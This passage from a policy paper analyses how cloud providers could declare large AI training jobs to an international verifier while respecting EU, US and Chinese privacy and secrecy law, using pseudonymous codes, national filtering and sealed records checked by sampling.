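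New York City's taxi commission made this mistake when it released records of about 173 million taxi trips in 2014. It had hashed the taxis' and drivers' licence numbers, but these followed a few known formats, so a software engineer, Vijay Pandurangan, was able to hash every possible number and recover the originals within hours.

A keyed hash prevents such guessing by including a secret key, in practice a long random number, in the calculation. Someone without the key cannot compute the codes for a list of candidates and so cannot test them. What the verifier can learn then depends on whether the providers use the same key, as these shortened codes show.

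| Provider | Operations | Code with separate keys | Code with a shared key |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 × 10^25 | 7c1e | a93f |
| Second | 4 × 10^25 | 52d0 | a93f |
| Third | 4 × 10^25 | e8b4 | a93f |
| What the verifier learns | | Three jobs, each below the threshold | One tenant with 1.2 × 10^26 operations |

A shared key therefore lets the verifier detect the split job without learning the developer's name. But providers would have to report jobs well below 10^26 operations, because otherwise the verifier wouldn't see the parts it needs to add up. With a reporting threshold of 10^25, the developer could still avoid detection by dividing its job among 13 providers, though that would be much harder than using three. The lower threshold would also make providers report more innocent customers.

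A developer could also rent the chips through three subsidiaries, each with its own registration number and therefore its own code. The providers could then add a code for the parent company. If the three companies had no common parent but the same beneficial owner, the providers would need a code for that person, and the GDPR would apply again.

### Who should hold the key?

The verifier must not have the key, since it could then test its list of candidates. Giving the key to every provider is also risky, because one leak would expose tenants everywhere. Under an agreement between the United States and China, providers in both countries would hold the key, and either government could order a provider to hand it over. That government could then identify tenants in the other country's declarations.

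A separate office could hold the key instead. In the simplest arrangement, a provider would send the office a tenant's registration number and receive the code in return. The office would then learn who all the large customers were, so the provider would also need a lawful way to disclose the list to the office.

A cryptographic method called an oblivious pseudorandom function solves this problem. The provider disguises the registration number by combining it with a random value. The office applies its key to the disguised number and sends back the result. The provider then removes the disguise to get the correct code, without learning the key or revealing the registration number to the office.

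A provider could still test names on a government's behalf by requesting codes for companies that are not its customers. The office would not see the names but could count the requests. If a provider with 40 large customers asked for 400 codes, the office could refuse and ask why. The agreement could also split the key between two offices in different countries, so that neither could produce codes alone.

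### What public facts reveal

Even if the key is well protected, a pseudonym hides only the customer's name. The rest of the record might show that tenant a93f used 10,000 H100s at a particular Irish data centre from March to May. If the Paris company had announced that it was renting chips in Ireland and then released a large model in July, the verifier would probably guess who a93f was.

Companies announce many of their largest computing deals, and researchers track big data centres through building permits and satellite images. Baker and colleagues suggest supplementing a verification system with satellite images and open-source information. The same sources would help a verifier identify tenants meant to remain anonymous.

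Once the verifier had connected the code to the Paris company, it could identify every other job reported under that code, including earlier ones. Changing the key each year would limit this to one year's jobs, but a developer could then hide a large job by running it across the changeover. The providers could make the tenant harder to recognise by rounding the number of chips or leaving out the site, but without the site, inspectors would not know where to go.

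### What the EU's Court of Justice decided

The main EU judgment on coded data is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), or *EDPS v SRB*. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, wrote down or converted investors' holdings in a Spanish bank and sold the bank. It later invited the affected shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated, and sent 1,104 of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a random code instead of a name, and only the Board could link the codes to names.

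Five people complained that the Board had not told them that Deloitte might receive their comments. The EU's data protection supervisor argued that coded data are always personal data as long as somebody can link them back to a person. The Court rejected this argument in September 2025, holding that the same data can be personal for the sender, which has the names, but not for a recipient that cannot realistically identify anyone.

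The Court set two conditions for this. The recipient must be unable to undo the coding while it controls the data, and the coding must actually prevent the recipient from identifying people by other means, such as comparing the data with other information. The Court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Deloitte met the conditions.

The judgment concerned the regulation that applies to EU institutions, but the Court interprets the equivalent terms in the GDPR the same way. In our example, the judgment affects codes for individuals, such as the engineer and the beneficial owners, but not a code for the Paris company.

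The GDPR would still apply to the Irish subsidiary if it replaced the engineer's name with a code. The subsidiary still has the name, so the coded record remains personal data for the subsidiary, which needs a legal basis to disclose it. The subsidiary must also tell the engineer about the verifier. The Board lost on this point because the Court judged the duty to inform people from the sender's position when the sender collected the data.

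It is less certain whether the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad apply. The subsidiary could argue that a verifier who cannot identify anyone is not receiving personal data. The Court did not decide this, although the EDPB had warned it that the lower court's approach might let companies send coded data to other countries without restriction. The Court replied that coded data remain protected if they later reach someone who can identify the people behind them. A cautious provider would therefore still look for a valid transfer ground.

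### Could a verifier meet the Court's conditions?

An inspectorate that kept the codes to itself would have a reasonable case that they are not personal data in its hands, but sharing them with its members would weaken that case. If the inspectorate is likely to pass the records on, and the next recipient may have realistic means of identifying people, the records are personal data for both. In its 2026 draft guidelines, the EDPB includes foreign intelligence agencies among those who might identify people, and notes that laws that restrain domestic authorities may not restrain them.

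The treaty could forbid its members to identify anyone. The Court has accepted that a means of identification might not count if the law prohibits it, and the EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law. But evidence can overturn that assumption, for example evidence that nobody enforces the ban, that others have broken similar bans, or that the gains from breaking it outweigh the risks. An intelligence agency would gain a great deal from learning who works on a rival country's best models. A ban in a contract would carry less weight, because the EDPB doesn't treat it as a legal prohibition.

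The verifier's own powers may cause more difficulty. When the customer coded a93f exceeds the threshold, somebody has to find out who it is, so an agreement would probably give the verifier a way to obtain the name. According to the EDPB, a recipient is reasonably likely to use any means of access to identifying information that the law provides. A beneficial owner's coded record could then be personal data for the verifier from the start, even if the verifier never asked for the name.

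Requiring the verifier to go through a national authority might not change this. In *Breyer* (2016), a website operator kept visitors' IP addresses but did not know their names. If there was a cyberattack, German law apparently allowed the operator to contact the authorities, who could get the names from internet providers. The Court held that this was enough to make the visitors identifiable.

Shared codes also reveal more than the codes in *EDPS v SRB*, where each comment had its own code and Deloitte could not use the codes to connect comments by the same author. In a closer example from the EDPB's draft, several websites send an advertising company codes derived from visitors' devices. The company doesn't know anyone's name, but it uses the codes to follow people between sites and choose their advertisements. The EDPB considers those people identifiable because the company can tell them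 apart and treat them differently. A verifier would be doing much the same if it used a shared code to connect one owner's companies and then investigated them.

The draft also sets out three tests for anonymous data, which Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) summarises. A record must not contain a combination of details unique to one person, nobody must be able to link it to another record about that person by means they are reasonably likely to use, and nobody must be able to draw a specific and meaningful inference from it. A shared code for a beneficial owner would fail the second test because it is meant to link records about the same owner. Data that fail a test may still be anonymous, but the provider has to analyse them further before calling them that.

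### The guidelines and the proposed reform

The EDPB had taken a stricter position in its *Guidelines 01/2025* on pseudonymisation, adopted in January 2025, eight months before the judgment. It held that data remain personal if anyone could use additional information to attribute them to an individual, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). It has since consulted 115 people from industry, universities, law firms and public bodies about how to apply the judgment, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. The newer anonymisation guidelines follow the judgment, but they are also a draft, open for comment until 30 October 2026.

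The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have changed the GDPR so that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information would not have become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify someone. This would have helped an inspectorate that shared coded records with its members, but not the provider that held the names.

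The EDPB opposed the change, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, reportedly removed it from its compromise text. In July 2026, Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* described its chances in the final negotiations as uncertain. An agreement should therefore not depend on the change becoming law.

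### Does a coded record still "pertain to" a US customer?

The Stored Communications Act's ban on giving customer records to US agencies covers any record "pertaining to" a customer. Since the ban doesn't extend to foreign verifiers, pseudonyms would matter mainly for jobs run in the United States that a provider had to report to the US national authority.

The Act's wording suggests that replacing customers' names with codes would not take the records outside it. The Act protects information about a customer and doesn't say that the information must identify the customer. A record of what tenant a93f did for 90 days still seems to pertain to that tenant. The Act's list of basic subscriber details also includes a "subscriber number or identity", so Congress evidently considered some codes to be customer information.

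In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), the federal appeals court for the western states treated a Facebook user's ID number as equivalent to a name or subscriber number under the Act. A provider could distinguish that case because anyone could use the number to find the user's Facebook page, whereas nobody can look up a keyed code. It could also argue that a record of an unidentifiable customer doesn't harm the privacy Congress wanted to protect. The argument is reasonable, but relying on it every month would be risky.

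A total over many customers is easier to defend, since it describes the service as a whole. One objection is that Congress expressly excluded aggregate data that identify nobody from the privacy rules of the Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984, but wrote no such exclusion into the Stored Communications Act two years later. The provider could reply that Congress didn't need one, because a total doesn't pertain to "a" customer. That reply would be much weaker for the Irish total in our example if the same three tenants were in Virginia, because the provider knows that one of them accounts for 90% of it.

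If courts accepted coded reports, the agency could receive the codes, notice that tenant a93f had exceeded the threshold, and subpoena that tenant's name if US law gave it the authority to do so. It would not need to know the other tenants' names. Until a court or Congress settles the question, the provider would be safer asking its customers to consent to both coded and named reports.

### Anonymous data in China

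China's privacy statute doesn't apply to anonymised information, which Article 73 defines as information that cannot identify a particular person and cannot be restored to a form that does. Information that identifies people only with the help of additional information is merely de-identified. A keyed code for the Hangzhou company's engineer is de-identified because the provider can link it back to the engineer. The drafters did not suggest, as the EU's judges did, that the answer might differ for a recipient without the key.

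This has little practical effect on a provider that stays within the 100,000-person allowance. The rules on "important data" matter more, and they don't depend on names. A foreign government can still learn a large cluster's location and computing power from a list showing that an unnamed tenant ran 10,000 chips in Inner Mongolia for 90 days.

Aggregation could increase the legal risk in China, where a national total could be a state secret even if no single job record is. In Europe, a national total generally exposes a tenant less than a single job record does.

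Using codes and totals doesn't avoid the approval rule in Article 36 of the Data Security Law either, because the rule covers all data stored in China. If the key office were in Vienna, a Chinese provider would have to send it a disguised registration number for each tenant. The office could not read the number, but a Chinese official might still regard the exchange as an export of data, so it would be sensible to include it in the approval.

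### Contracts, trade secrets and blocking statutes

Codes and totals help more with secrecy rules, because much of the commercial value of a job record comes from knowing whose job it was. A competitor gains little by learning that somebody used 21.6 million chip-hours in Ireland. If nobody could recognise the Paris company, it would struggle to prove that the disclosure had revealed a trade secret or caused it a loss.

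A contract may still forbid the disclosure. Microsoft's terms protect a customer's confidential information even if the recipient cannot identify the customer, so disclosing a pseudonymised record of one job could breach them. A total across many customers is more plausibly the provider's own business information. Providers could avoid disputes over this by stating in their contracts that they may report both pseudonymised records and totals.

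Blocking statutes depend more on what the information reveals about the country. The French statute prohibits disclosures that could harm France's essential economic interests, and the country has so few developers of large models that replacing names with codes would hardly disguise the biggest one. A national total would be safer unless that developer accounted for most of it. In Switzerland, removing a customer's identity is a common precaution under Article 273, but it works only if the recipient cannot infer the name from the remaining details.

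### What each technique achieves

The GDPR column below concerns only the people in a declaration, and the Stored Communications Act column only reports to US agencies.

| Technique | GDPR | Stored Communications Act | Chinese law | Contracts, trade secrets and blocking statutes | What the verifier can still check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals by site or country | Usually does not apply, unless a total reveals one person's use | Probably no ban if many tenants contribute, but doubtful if one dominates | Approval rules still apply, and a national total may be more sensitive than one record | Much less risk, unless one tenant dominates | Whether the declared use fits the available chips, but not who ran a job or whether someone split it |
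| Unkeyed hash | Applies, because the verifier can guess the name | Ban probably applies | Privacy and approval rules still apply | Little help, because the verifier can guess the name | Almost everything that names would show, including split jobs |
| Keyed codes, with a different key for each provider | Applies to the provider, but perhaps not to the verifier | Ban probably applies | Privacy and approval rules still apply | Less risk if the site and dates do not identify the tenant, though a contract may still forbid disclosure | The size of each job and a tenant's other jobs with the same provider, but not a job split between providers |
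| Keyed codes, with one key for all providers | Applies to the provider, and probably to the verifier if it links records about a person or can obtain the name | Ban probably applies | Privacy and approval rules still apply, perhaps also to exchanges with a foreign key office | As with separate keys, but identifying one job exposes all the tenant's others | Jobs split between providers as well, unless the tenant uses companies with no shared code |

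## Can a national authority filter the declarations?

On the filtered route, the national authority would replace customers' names with codes, or combine the figures into totals, before a declaration reaches the verifier. Chemical companies and banks have reported through their own governments for years, and their experience suggests that a national authority can relieve the provider of most of its legal problems, although some of them pass to the state. The verifier then has to trust a government that may have something to hide.

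### How the chemical regime protects company secrets

A 1999 order, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, makes the State Department the US national authority for chemical weapons. The Commerce Department writes the reporting rules for industry. National law also determines part of what companies report. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals* exempts mixtures from reporting if they contain less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical.

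Once a declaration reaches the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's secrecy rules apply. Under its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex), the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs. Its staff see confidential records only if their work requires it, and as far as possible they store the records in a form that does not directly identify the plant.

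A member state can designate the information it supplies as confidential and choose the level of protection. The OPCW (2017) sets out three levels in its confidentiality policy.

| Level | What a leak could do to the treaty, a state, a company or a person | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudice their interests | Routine confidential correspondence with a member state |
| Protected | Cause substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production processes |
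| Highly Protected | Cause serious damage | Sample analyses, site plans, a detailed list of customers and the quantities sold to each |

The last example closely resembles a tenant declaration. Under the policy, inspectors normally see a customer list only during a visit, and the plant can keep the list on site afterwards. A cloud regime would routinely collect the same kind of list and send it abroad.

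OPCW staff must never disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, even after they leave. They also sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The organisation must notify a member state at least 30 days before an employee gets access to confidential information about activities there. If a cloud regime had the same rule, the US government would know in advance which officials were going to read American records.

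If a member state alleges a leak, the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, must investigate. He can suspend a suspect during the investigation and discipline anyone he finds responsible. After a serious breach, he can also waive the person's legal immunity so that a national court can try them. Disputes between a state and the organisation go to a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of five world regions. The commission tries to mediate, and its recommendations are not binding unless two states in a dispute agree in advance to arbitration. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW itself is not liable for leaks by its staff.

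### When the secret belongs to a customer

A chemical company can ask its government to protect the secrets it declares. But the Irish subsidiary would declare the Paris company's secrets, so the Paris company would have no part in deciding their level of protection. The OPCW's criteria count harm to any commercial firm, so the risk to an AI developer could still justify the highest level.

France might not have one either. The Confidentiality Annex lets a state designate information as confidential if the information was obtained from that state and refers to it. With a chemical plant, the same country usually meets both conditions. Here the information would come from Ireland, but much of it would refer to a French company. Ireland would probably choose the level of protection, and France would have to persuade either Ireland or the Director-General to raise it. Only member states can make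 a formal allegation after a leak, so the Paris company would need a government to complain on its behalf.

Sharing the declarations among members is a greater problem. The Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to give members the data they need to be sure that the others are complying, including every state's annual declarations, even those with the highest classification. If an AI agreement copied this rule and the declarations contained names, the engineer's name would reach every member government, including those of the United States and China. The chemical regime's secrecy rules therefore protect companies mainly from competitors and the public, and much less from foreign governments, which a large AI developer has most reason to fear.

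### The US implementing law

Section 6744 of the U.S. Code, part of the US law that implements the treaty, exempts confidential business information in chemical reports from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records. A federal official who wilfully leaks such information, knowing that this is forbidden, faces up to five years in prison. The section also applies to OPCW employees.

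Despite the exemption, the government must give the information to the OPCW and other member states as the treaty requires, and to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if its chairman or senior minority member asks in writing. It must also share the information with other federal agencies to enforce the chemical weapons law "or any other law". In a cloud regime, a rule like this last one could let agencies use a report filed for an AI treaty as evidence in a tax or export-control case. Few tenants would consent to that, and it would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's limits on reusing personal data.

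A final exception covers disclosures in the national interest, with a safeguard that would suit cloud customers. The national authority must normally give 30 days' notice to the company that submitted the information. If the information is about another person or company, they must get notice too, and can object at a hearing. The Paris company would be such a third party if its chips were in Virginia. But the notice rule does not apply to routine transfers to the OPCW, so under a cloud rule copied directly from this one, a customer would get no warning before its record went to the verifier.

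The OPCW excludes liability for leaks, but US law also lets the owner of leaked proprietary information sue the United States, even if an international inspector caused the leak. The government cannot claim immunity. The owner must give a year's notice of its main claim, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. If the owner then presents enough initial evidence of a leak, the government has to disprove it. The U.S. Code also imposes sanctions for at least ten years on foreign companies that knowingly helped to cause an unauthorised disclosure, and for at least five years on foreign governments that did. The president can waive the sanctions on governments.

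A cloud statute could give tenants the same right to sue. It would have to specify who owns a job record, since the provider writes it but the tenant suffers most if it leaks.

### Two routes in tax reporting

Banks are a closer comparison than chemical companies, because banks report on their customers. The 2010 US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) requires foreign banks to report accounts held by American taxpayers to the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A bank that refuses generally loses 30% of the payments it receives from US securities, according to Mondaq's *EU Court Of Justice To Examine GDPR Compliance*.

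Many banks could not have complied without breaking their own countries' privacy or secrecy laws, so the United States negotiated two kinds of agreement with foreign governments. Under Model 1, which most EU countries use, banks report to their own tax authority, which forwards the data to the IRS. Under Model 2, banks report directly to the IRS, and their government removes the legal obstacles. Model 1 corresponds to the filtered route and Model 2 to the direct route.

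Switzerland chose Model 2. Its agreement gave Swiss banks the permission they needed under Article 271 of the Criminal Code and required them to ask existing American customers for consent. For customers who refused, the bank reported only the number of accounts and their total value. The IRS could then ask the Swiss tax authority for details of those accounts. New customers had to consent before they could open an account. In June 2024 Switzerland signed a Model 1 agreement to replace this arrangement.

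A cloud provider could do something similar by naming the tenants who agreed to it and reporting a total for the rest. A developer planning a forbidden run would presumably refuse to be named, so the verifier would have to follow up on any total large enough to include such a run. The effectiveness of this approach would then depend largely on how quickly the national authority answered.

### The Belgian case

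Belgium's courts are now considering whether reports that pass through a national authority comply with EU data protection law. Belgium signed its agreement with the United States in 2014, and RegFollower classes it as Model 1A, the reciprocal version of Model 1. Belgian banks send each American customer's name, address, date of birth, tax number, account number, balance and income to the finance ministry every year, and the ministry forwards them to the IRS.

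The complainant, whom the courts call JC, is an "accidental American", who has US citizenship because he was born in the United States but has no other real tie to it. In 2020 his bank asked him to fill in a US tax form, and he and an association of accidental Americans complained to the data protection authority. In May 2023 the authority found the transfers unlawful and prohibited them. The Market Court, a Brussels appeal court, annulled that decision in December 2023 and sent the case back to a differently composed panel, as the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025) recounts.

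The new panel reached much the same conclusion in April 2025. Freshfields' *Belgian DPA's new FATCA ruling adds pressure on EU-US data transfers* reports that the panel found breaches of the rules on proportionality, transparency and international transfers. The panel gave the ministry a year to comply, whereas the first decision had imposed an immediate ban. It also found that the ministry had never assessed the risks to the people concerned, according to PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA* (2026).

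The ministry appealed again, and in late 2025 the Market Court referred 13 questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (2026) lists them in full. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled yet, and PPC Land expects a judgment in 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, the association has published an online tool that writes letters asking the ministry to erase a person's data. The Brussels Times' *Sharing tax records with US* counted 27 letters soon after the launch. Pinner's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps* (2026) reports that the leader of an accidental Americans' group fears draft EU legislation could weaken the limits on systematic transfers.

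Both of the authority's decisions were against the ministry, not JC's bank. Model 1 thus moved responsibility for the transfer from the company to the state, as the filtered route would in our example, but it did not make the transfer lawful.

The authority objected mainly to what the ministry sent. The agreement covers American customers whether or not anyone suspects them of avoiding tax, and sets no limit on how long the IRS may keep the data. It exempts accounts below $50,000, but the Market Court noted that this depends on the banks' goodwill. AI declarations with a high threshold would be more selective. The ministry also removed no names, so the case provides little evidence about an authority that does.

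Belgium's main defence would not be available for an AI agreement. Article 96 of the GDPR preserves international agreements that member states concluded before 24 May 2016, if they complied with the EU law of the time, and any AI agreement would be far too recent. If Belgium won on this ground, the judgment could leave the most useful questions unanswered, because the Market Court asked most of them only in case Article 96 does not protect the older agreement. One is whether a treaty must itself contain the safeguards for personal data or national law can supply them. Another is whether the public-interest exception allows automatic transfers, and whether it matters that the other country sends comparable data in return.

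The outcome is hard to predict. France's highest administrative court upheld an equivalent agreement in 2019, but the Market Court found the French ruling's reasoning on the main points brief and noted that the ruling predated a stricter 2022 EU judgment on tax data. Mishcon de Reya's *24 Apr 2025 decision from Belgian Data Protection Authority* notes that other European regulators have decided the issue in different ways. The law firm has brought complaints against FATCA.

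If a victory for JC stopped the agreements from applying, Mondaq warns, European banks might have to deal with the US regime directly. They would then face the 30% tax if they withheld the data and European penalties if they sent it.

### How the filtered route fares under each law

The table compares the filtered route with a provider's direct report to a foreign verifier. It assumes that a national statute requires the provider to report.

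| Law | What filtering changes | What still needs a solution |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The provider discloses data only to an authority in the EU, under a legal duty | The authority may need its own ground for sending personal data abroad |
| Stored Communications Act | The report now goes to the US government, which the Act restricts | The statute must override the Act, or every customer must consent |
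| Chinese law | The provider sends nothing abroad | The government can withhold any record |
| Contracts and trade secrets | The law requires the disclosure, which is a standard exception | The authority needs secrecy rules of its own |
| Blocking statutes | The provider no longer reports to a foreign authority | The treaty must let the government pass the information on |

The filtered route suits China best. The provider in Inner Mongolia would report to a Chinese ministry, as chemical companies already do. Because the government would decide what could be sent abroad, the provider would not have to seek approval for its own exports or guess what officials might regard as intelligence.

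In Europe, filtering works well if the authority removes the personal data. The Irish authority could keep the engineer's name and send the verifier the details of the job with the company's name or a keyed code. If the verifier later needed to question someone, it could ask for that one person's name and give its reasons. The public-interest exception fits such a request much better than a monthly list. Ireland could also invoke national security for its own transfers to the verifier, an argument Belgium could hardly make for tax data.

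The United States is the exception, because the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers can report to the US government but apparently not what they can report to a foreign verifier. FATCA combines direct reporting with reporting through governments, so in theory American providers could report directly while European and Chinese providers went through their governments. But the US government would be very unlikely to accept an arrangement in which an inspectorate in Vienna learned about large American training runs before it did.

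### The credibility objection

If a national authority filters the declarations, the government could leave out a job that was secretly training a banned model, whether in a state laboratory or at a national company it was protecting.

FATCA is a weak comparison because Belgium has no strong reason to hide Americans' bank accounts from the IRS, and the IRS suspects the account holders of avoiding tax, not the Belgian government. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better one. The OPCW's policy forbids states from using secrecy classifications to conceal a violation, and international inspectors can visit the plants. But governments have kept some control. The US implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection if it may threaten national security, and the exemption for dilute mixtures keeps some production out of the reports.

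A verifier could reduce its dependence on the national authority by obtaining proof of what the provider originally recorded, without receiving the records themselves.

### Sealing the records

Suppose the providers in one country record 200 large jobs in a month. Before they report to the national authority, they make a cryptographic commitment to each record. The provider hashes the record together with a long random number and sends the resulting string to the verifier, but keeps the record and the random number.

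The random number stops the verifier from working out the contents by testing guesses, as Vijay Pandurangan did with the New York taxi numbers. If the verifier later asks to see a record, the provider hands over the record and its random number. The verifier runs both through the same function and compares the result with the string it already holds. If anyone has changed even one digit, the strings will not match.

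The provider can seal each field separately. It could then reveal the number of chips, the hours and the site while keeping the tenant's name sealed. It could also leave the engineer's details out of the sealed record.

The provider should send the strings straight to the verifier, so that the national authority cannot replace them. An American provider could probably do this under the Stored Communications Act, but a Chinese provider would be wise to get approval first.

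A seal shows only that a record has not changed since the provider sealed it. If the provider recorded the 10,000-chip job as a 1,000-chip job from the start, the false record would still match its seal. The verifier therefore needs to compare each opened record with the state's declaration and with evidence from the data centre, such as power readings, a chip count or a partial re-run of the job. If the declaration doesn't match the record, the authority has altered or omitted something. Checking against evidence from the data centre is essential if the provider and the government are working together. It is also difficult, because a re-run needs a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

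### Opening a sample

Checking all 200 records this way would be expensive and would reveal every job, so the verifier can open a random sample instead. Suppose five of the 200 records are false, the verifier opens 40, and it recognises any false record it opens.

The sample misses all five only if every one of them is among the 160 unopened records. The chance that the first is among them is 160 in 200. If it is, the chance for the second is 159 in 199, and so on:

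160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197 × 156/196 ≈ 0.32

The verifier therefore finds at least one false record with a probability of about 68%. The next table gives the result for other numbers.

| False records among 200 | 20 opened | 40 opened | 90 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 41% | 68% | 95% |
| 10 | 66% | 90% | Over 99% |

A 68% chance of exposure would deter many companies, but perhaps not a government that expected a decisive advantage from the model. A 90-day job would appear in three monthly reports, however, and if the state falsified five records in each, checking an independent sample of 40 records from every report would raise the chance of exposure to about 97%.

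The top row is less reassuring, because a forbidden training run may need only one false record, and a sample of 40 would miss it four times out of five. The verifier could open every record above a certain size, but the state would understate the job's size to stay below the threshold. A large understatement is easier to detect from power use, because 10,000 busy chips use far more power than 1,000. To make each understatement smaller, the state would have to spread the job over more records, and a random sample would then be more likely to include one of them.

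The chance of catching at least one of the five false records would also fall, from 68% to about 41%, if inspectors recognised only half of the false ones they opened.

A third party or a public source of random numbers should determine the sample after the seals arrive. Otherwise, the state could falsify only the records it knew would stay closed, or the verifier could pick the tenants its members most wanted to know about. Exemptions also have to be very rare. If a government may refuse to open five records a month on national security grounds, it can use those refusals to keep false records closed.

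Sampling protects tenants less over time than a single month suggests. If 40 of 200 records are opened each month, a tenant has a 20% chance of exposure that month. A tenant that appears in every monthly report has a 93% chance of having at least one record opened within a year. The provider could limit the harm by keeping the name sealed unless something looked wrong, or by letting inspectors read the record on site without taking a copy. Any fields the provider opened would bypass the national authority's filter and go directly to the verifier, so the laws on direct disclosure would apply to them.

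### Records that nobody made

Sampling cannot find a job that the provider never recorded. If the provider runs 200 jobs but seals accurate records of only 199, the verifier could open all 199 and find nothing wrong.

At a known data centre, the missing job leaves a gap in the total chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips can supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the sealed records account for only 15 million, the other 6.6 million would be enough for about 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, which is ten times the threshold for a ban in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues. The operator might say that the chips were idle, and power readings could help to check this. The verifier must also know how many chips the cluster has. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count them and install cameras to make sure that none are removed.

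The records would not reveal a secret data centre. The verifier would need sources outside the filtering state's control. Wasil and colleagues consider several, along with ways to defeat them. Infrared satellite images can show the heat from a large cluster, but a state could put the cluster underground or release the heat into a lake. Unusual electricity use is another sign, unless the data centre is inside a power plant. Customs records can reveal imports of AI chips but not chips made at home. An employee might report the site but could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets.

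Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips from the factory onwards than search for hidden buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips. They also expect violators to spread a training run over many small sites, each harder to spot from outside than one large cluster.

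## What would a treaty and national statutes have to change?

Governments made most of the rules that hinder declarations, so they could change them. They have less freedom with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the US Constitution, which rank above any treaty. An agreement could remove other obstacles, but how many depends on its legal form and whether its members pass implementing laws.

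| Instrument | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding accord | Gives providers no legal basis and no transfer ground | Leaves the Stored Communications Act as it is | Officials could still approve declarations |
| Executive agreement | Has the same effect as a treaty if it binds both sides | Cannot override a statute unless Congress has authorised it | Has the same effect as a treaty if it binds both sides |
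| Treaty that binds only states | Can supply a transfer ground, but gives companies no duty to report | Gives companies no duty to report | Gives officials a treaty to follow when they decide on approval |
| Treaty with implementing laws | Can supply both a duty and a transfer ground, within the limits of the Charter | Can override the Act, within the limits of the Constitution | Can supply both a duty and a standing approval |

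An executive agreement is an international agreement that the US president concludes without the Senate vote the Constitution requires for treaties. It binds the United States under international law just as a treaty does, so the choice between the two would make no difference to the EU or China.

A non-binding accord would achieve least in Europe and perhaps most in China, where officials can approve the export of declarations without a treaty. China carried out the 2022 audit-inspection protocol, an arrangement between regulators, without having to amend a statute. But under a non-binding accord, officials could also stop the declarations without violating a treaty.

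### What the EU's Charter requires of a treaty

An agreement that the EU joins becomes part of EU law and takes precedence over ordinary legislation such as the GDPR. But it ranks below the EU's founding treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so negotiators could not waive the engineer's rights to privacy and data protection.

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in Opinion 1/15, its 2017 ruling on a draft agreement with Canada. The agreement would have let airlines send Canada their booking records, including each passenger's name, itinerary, contact details and method of payment, so that Canada could look for terrorists and serious criminals. An airline is in much the same position as a cloud provider, because it collects customers' details for its own business and a foreign authority then wants them for security.

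Parts of the opinion would help an AI agreement. The Court accepted that an international agreement can count as "law" under the Charter, because the European Parliament has to approve it much as it approves legislation. It also accepted the systematic transfer of every passenger's data without suspicion, because the purpose was to find dangerous people the authorities did not already know about, and records of known suspects would not have done that. Supporters of declarations could make the same argument about developers that secretly split their jobs between providers.

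The comparison has limits. The Court also relied on the fact that everyone who flies to Canada must go through border checks, whereas renting chips involves no such check. The Court had some evidence that the transfers worked, which a new declaration regime would lack. These records had helped Canada arrest 178 people in a year when 28 million passengers flew between Canada and the EU.

The Court found three of the agreement's 19 data headings too vague, a fault that negotiators could easily repeat. One covered frequent-flyer benefits and ended in "etc.", another covered "all available contact information", and a third allowed general remarks of any kind. The Court accepted the heading on payments only because the European Commission explained that it was limited to payment for the ticket. The payment field in our declaration would need a similar limit.

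The draft also gave Canada too much freedom to reuse the records. Once Canada had checked passengers and let them in, it needed new, objective reasons to use their data again, and normally prior approval from a court or independent body. After passengers left, it could keep their records only if objective evidence showed they might still be a risk. It could pass records to another country only if the EU had an equivalent agreement with that country or had found its data protection adequate. The Court also required Canada to notify passengers individually of such uses and to put a fully independent authority in charge of supervision, which the draft would have let a body do under instructions from another.

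After an adverse opinion, an agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the EU changes its founding treaties (Court of Justice, *The Court declares that the agreement envisaged between the European Union and Canada*, 2017). The EU and Canada signed the original text of their passenger name record (PNR) agreement in 2014 but did not sign a new one until October 2024. Parliament approved the new text by 521 votes to 90 (European Parliament, *EU/Canada Agreement*, 2025). When the EU completed its side in April 2025, Canada still had to ratify the agreement (Wahl, *Council Concluded EU-Canada PNR Agreement*). Eleven years would be too long for an AI agreement, which is a good argument for keeping personal data out of its first version.

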